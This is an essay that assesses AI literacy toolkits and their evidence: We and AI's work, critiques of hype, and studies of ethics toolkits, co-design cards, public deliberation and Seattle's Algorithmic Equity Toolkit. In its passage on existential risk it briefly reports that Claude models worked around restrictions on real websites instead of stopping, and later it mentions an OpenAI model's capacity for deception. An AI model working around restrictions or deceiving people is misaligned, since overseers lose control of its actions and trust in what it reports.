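Duarte is interested in hype because she is interested in power. She and Kherroubi Garcia argue that when people know few facts about AI, those with money and a talent for storytelling can use the gaps to influence policy. One example from the dispute is the claim that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. Smith (2026), in *AI Skills Boost*, gave this as a reason for the programme. Duarte and her co-authors traced the figure to a consultancy's report on the benefits of Google's technology. In its own press release, the government gave a figure of up to £140 billion a year, and only executives from Google and LinkedIn mentioned £400 billion.

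Some of the scepticism has become less convincing. Carmi and colleagues refer to predictions that the AI "bubble" will burst, and say that chief executives aren't seeing the promised efficiency or profit. A fall in share prices would not make the technology less capable. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The doubts about efficiency are better supported. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research appears in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

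Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also call the emphasis on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, a "narrative trap" and a symptom of marketing and lobbying. They link the public's fear of losing control of AI to stories about catastrophe. Their essay is undated but seems to come from around 2024. The evidence has changed since, and a course that dismissed loss of control as marketing would now mislead its students. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

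We and AI's work on inevitability deals more directly with what people can do. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes to Duarte and colleagues, argues that calling technology inevitable makes it seem to advance independently of human choices. The paper collects cases of people who have acted contrary to this idea and sorts them into the four overlapping groups in its title. Resisting, for example, means organising against AI technologies, while reclaiming and reimagining can include using AI on one's own terms.

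The framework has since become the basis of the AI Resist List, a public catalogue of such efforts. According to Tech Policy Press' *The world is already resisting AI*, nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from the "Global Majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere outside the dominant Western countries.

The paper is right that no particular use of AI is inevitable. Liz Kendall, the minister who launched the expanded AI Skills Boost, came close to agreeing when she said that change was inevitable but its consequences were not. A school can turn down a marking program, and the baker can go back to reading applications. But neither decision will slow a laboratory in California. The paper is less convincing when it objects to using inevitability as a reason to prepare for "speculative AI developments". People can sensibly prepare for something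 that is only likely, just as they insure their houses without believing that a fire is inevitable.

### Judgment or ready-made conclusions

In *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies*, Guest, Suarez and van Rooij (2025) take a more sweeping position. They write about universities and research, and want academics to reject the technology industry's way of describing AI and simplistic comparisons between minds and computers. The AI literacies they propose have five overlapping parts: conceptual clarity, critical thinking, decoloniality (questioning ideas inherited from colonial rule), respect for expertise, and "slow science". They insist that AI must not drive change in education or research, "even positive change", and ask how academics can stop AI companies from having so much power.

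Read charitably, Guest and colleagues mean that teachers and researchers should settle their aims before considering whether a tool serves them, which Duarte could accept. But they have already decided much of what she wants the public to discuss. If an AI tutor turned out to help poorer pupils catch up, Duarte would still treat whether, when and how to use it as open questions. Taken literally, Guest and colleagues' position is that the school should not let the tutor change how it teaches, even for the better.

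Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education, objected that one could equally well build a set of AI literacies on peace, gender equality or ecological thinking, so the list of values depends on who writes it. Belshaw, who signed the 2025 letter and supports critical AI literacy, makes a related point in *AI Literacy without power analysis is just compliance training*. He says that anyone who defines "literacy" is making a "power move", because they are deciding what counts as literate behaviour.

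The same is true of We and AI. Carmi and colleagues fear that the government's courses will turn people into "AI boosters", and a course based only on the Resist List could just as easily turn them into opponents. Duarte's habit in 2020 of including good uses of AI, such as the Ugandan radio project, is a partial safeguard. Students also need cases in which the answer is unclear. The baker's program is unfair to Amina, but a version that ignored postcodes and learned from better data might find good applicants whom the staff's friends and relatives would never have mentioned. A student who argued for keeping the corrected program, with someone to check its results, would still have understood the course.

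## What is known about whether such toolkits work

No evaluation, usage figure or independent review of the Race and AI Toolkit appears to be public. The closest evidence comes from studies of similar resources and from a course that We and AI helped teach.

A toolkit can "work" by changing people's knowledge, attitudes or actions, or by changing the AI system itself. Suppose that Amina, the applicant whom the baker's program rejected, goes through one at her local library. She might learn that a postcode can be a proxy for race. She might trust hiring software less or feel more confident about questioning it. She might ask the baker how the program ranked her. And the baker might correct the program or drop it, which is the only one of these results that would help the next applicant from her neighbourhood.

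### What toolkits leave out

Whether a toolkit can lead to action depends partly on its contents. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examined the contents of AI ethics toolkits, most of them meant for people who build AI. In mid-2021 its three authors searched research papers and Google, much as a technology worker looking for help might, and found 57 candidates. They narrowed these to 27 that gave specific guidance and showed some sign of use. Each author closely read a third of them and picked out passages about ethics, the people involved, the work required and the workplace, and then all three sorted the passages into themes together.

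Technology companies helped produce 16 of the 27 toolkits, and 11 included open-source code. The intended users were mostly developers, data scientists and designers. Three toolkits listed advocates among their users, and one listed community groups.

The study found that the help the toolkits gave did not match the work they called for. Many described fairness as a social problem that needed many kinds of people to address it, but most of the practical help was for programmers adjusting models. One recommended "power-aware" engagement with the community without explaining how to do it. In another, the design firm IDEO encouraged every member of a team to raise a "Pause flag" if a product did not feel human-centred. Earlier research had found that pressure to finish on time discourages people from raising such concerns, yet only one of the 27 toolkits offered material on organising at work.

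The emphasis on code probably has little bearing on a toolkit for the public. The study excluded classroom materials and resources that mainly inform, and it acknowledged that it might have missed toolkits from non-profits. The gap between what toolkits aim to do and the help they give is more relevant. Duarte's advice that employees start with small questions partly addresses this gap, because small questions are less risky, but employees also need to know what to do if a manager brushes the question off.

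Another worry in the paper applies to almost any toolkit. People can use a toolkit in many places because its makers have left out local detail, which each user then has to put back. A lesson about the American health software would teach Amina what a proxy is, but not that the Information Commissioner's Office regulates how the baker uses her personal data.

The study examined the toolkits but did not observe anyone using them, so it measured none of the four outcomes. It is good at identifying missing advice, but it can't show how much difference that advice would make.

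### Knowledge

Freya Smith, Sadek and Mougenot did measure an effect on users. Their paper, *Empowering end-users in co-designing AI* (2023), describes a set of cards for people without technical training who are helping to design an AI system. The cards cover 16 competencies from an existing AI literacy framework and are meant to prompt ideas and questions as well as to inform.

People who used the cards gave more critical feedback and asked a wider range of questions about AI. Both increases were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Significant increases can still be small, and Imperial College London, where Smith made the cards, gives no figure for their size in its summary of the project. The range of questions can also overstate how much people understood, because someone who has just read about training data on a card may well ask about it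 without understanding the answer.

The researchers also tried the cards in a design workshop with six people, and reported that the AI practitioners and the other participants developed a shared vision. This is encouraging, but people who agree to design something together might have developed one without the cards. The work has continued with a journal article by Smith, Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Codesigning AI with End-Users*, and Chinese and Japanese versions of the cards.

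Offering criticism and asking questions go a little beyond knowledge, because people have to speak up. But they were talking to researchers who had invited them to speak up. The measures also covered AI in general, so they can't show whether anyone became better at recognising racial bias.

*AI Toolkit*, a 2025 paper, describes a resource that taught ethics more explicitly. It combines software with essays containing code that readers can run. Teachers at several institutions tried the essays in humanities courses on responsible AI. Based on these pilots and usability tests, the paper concludes that the resource was easy to navigate and helped people understand AI and its ethical implications. This is evidence about knowledge, though "ethical implications" covers much more than bias. The students also had a teacher and a timetable, unlike a member of the public who downloads a toolkit at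 home.

A stricter test of knowledge would use a case that is not in the toolkit. For example, after people have studied the American health software that used past spending as a proxy for illness, a researcher could describe a school that uses parents' past spending on private tutors to predict which pupils need extra lessons. People who see that this would overlook pupils from poor families have learned the general idea and not just the health software example.

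### Attitudes

The best evidence about We and AI's own teaching comes from an Ada Lovelace Institute project on what people think AI for the public good should mean. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) reports that 47 people from Belfast, Brixton and Southampton took part in late 2024. Local researchers recruited them, with particular attention to groups that AI research usually leaves out. The participants were the kind of people We and AI most wants to reach. A third said they had experienced poverty, about a quarter had a disability, and many of those in Brixton came from its longstanding Black communities.

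The participants first met in their own towns to discuss the public good. They then joined three online sessions, which Duarte and her colleague Lizzie Remfry helped design and deliver, and met again for a final workshop. The first online session introduced the history of AI, the data it uses, and the workers and equipment behind it. The second presented historical, social and geographical examples of bias, and participants then tried prompts in a generative AI program to look for bias themselves. They also saw how to build a simple model by sorting pictures of faces by emotion, which requires someone to decide what counts as an angry face. The third session covered regulation and whose interests designers overlook, and ended with a role play about difficult trade-offs.

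Part of this course would need rewriting now. Participants learned that AI is built for specific tasks and can't apply knowledge to new situations as humans can, which poorly describes the agents that now complete research tasks without help. The lesson that AI isn't neutral is much less dated.

Some participants learned the basics, and one admitted to not having known what AI was before the sessions. But learning about AI also made people somewhat more uncertain. Few had heard of predictive AI or followed the arguments about emotion recognition, and finding out about one unfamiliar technology made them wonder what others existed. They offered hopeful ideas but hedged them heavily. Some felt unable to imagine a future for AI without clearer evidence about its consequences.

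Greater uncertainty about AI can be a sign of good teaching. Someone who thinks of AI as Netflix recommendations and Alexa has a simple view of it, and a more accurate view will probably be less settled. A survey that measured success by confidence would count this as a failure. But uncertainty is a problem for an organisation that wants the public to have more power. Participants asked for projections of every possible future, and people who wait for those will never be ready to object to anything.

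Some participants changed their attitudes because of others in the group. One arrived "very cynical" and fearful, and became more hopeful after talking to people with strong views about the good AI could do. Several participants with ADHD or dyslexia had found that AI tools let them work on equal terms with colleagues for the first time. O'Keeffe also found that role play, including imagined decisions at a GP's surgery, worked better than the arts-based exercises. A person reading a toolkit alone would miss both the conversations and the role play. But some participants in the group took fear as a sign of ignorance, and people with worries sometimes struggled to be heard.

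O'Keeffe's qualitative evidence comes from observers' notes, workshop exercises, interviews, and the diaries and other records that over a third of participants kept. Local researchers helped interpret it, and participants could challenge the findings in March 2025. These methods are good for learning what people think about AI, which was the project's purpose, but much weaker for testing whether the lessons worked. Everyone attended the same online sessions, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and participants were also following news stories about an OpenAI model's capacity for deception.

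Participants treated any real risk of discrimination as a red line, but it is hard to credit this to the session on bias. Fairness was already central to their idea of the public good, and some had described their own experiences of racism. The lessons did not create that conviction, though they may have helped participants apply it to AI.

We and AI's *To increase public power in AI decision making* presents the programme as a way to gain "deeper insights in public deliberation". It probably succeeded by that standard, since people who had barely heard of AI were soon discussing it in detail, but the standard doesn't cover what participants did afterwards.

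### Action and changed systems

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is much more directly connected to action, because its makers designed it for campaigners questioning public officials. Krafft, Young and colleagues developed it in Seattle with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington and two other civil rights groups, one Japanese American and one Muslim, as they describe in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (2021). They first considered writing for city government, but their partners persuaded them to write for community organisers instead and to explain less of the technology.

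The toolkit has four parts. A flowchart of yes-or-no questions helps people decide whether something is an automated decision system, which can include some uses of Microsoft Excel. A map with definitions shows how databases, surveillance equipment, companies and government agencies are connected. A worksheet lets people compare what the seller and the government say a system is for with the ways someone could misuse it. The last part lists questions for officials and companies about who, apart from the manufacturer, has tested the system's accuracy, how its users learn to recognise errors, and how anyone has checked the data for racial profiling.

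Such questions can be very effective if officials have to answer them. In 2026, British police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a face recognition match was only a lead, a problem the question about training might have exposed.

The researchers and their partners had to agree on what the questions were for. Academics who study fairness might ask how a city can make face recognition equally accurate for everyone and also reduce surveillance. Those goals are in real tension, but an official couldn't answer the question. The civil rights groups preferred "tough but answerable" questions, and the researchers came to agree. If an official can't say who tested a system, campaigners can use that. The researchers also dropped a checklist that would have rated each technology as low, medium or high risk, and decided against recommending a ban on face recognition, because they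 wanted community groups to reach their own conclusions. This makes the toolkit a good model for anyone worried about teaching people what to think.

Krafft and colleagues tested drafts with three paid panels of activists. One panel worked for racial and social justice, one for immigrants' rights and one for people who had been in prison. In response to their comments, the team shortened the toolkit and added more about harm. After the ACLU published it in May 2020, the team tested it in a one-hour video session with members of a local civil rights coalition who had not used it before. The team introduced each part in less than a minute, then asked participants to think aloud while applying it to software for assessing defendants before trial, a face recognition app and a COVID contact-tracing app.

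Everyone managed to use the materials, and most found the list of questions very useful. Some were surprised at how many things counted as automated decision systems. Two people working on state campaigns said the toolkit would inform their lobbying. The trial therefore offers some evidence about participants' knowledge, attitudes and intentions, but it is weak because the ACLU both published the toolkit and ran the meeting, and allies tend to judge each other's work favourably. Krafft and colleagues do not report whether the two campaigners later used the questions, or whether any official changed a decision as a result.

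Seattle also gave campaigners an unusual advantage. A law strengthened in 2017 required the city to publish a list of its surveillance technologies, report on the effects of each one and invite public comment before the council considered it. The same toolkit would probably achieve less where officials can ignore campaigners' questions.

Measuring action properly would take a far bigger study than any of these. Suppose that 2% of people would normally challenge an automated decision in a given year, and that a toolkit doubles this to 4%, an impressive result. Among 47 people, the number of challengers would rise from about one to about two, which no one could distinguish from luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,140 people with the toolkit and as many without it. A quiz at the end of a workshop is much cheaper,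 but evaluations that stop there make it easier to blame individuals for harms that institutions cause, a habit that Data & Society criticises in talk of "AI literacy".

Changes to systems are rarer still, and even a trial of that size might not record one. A more practical study would follow individual cases and record who asked a question, what the official replied and whether the council approved the technology anyway. Seattle's public reports and council decisions would have provided much of the material.
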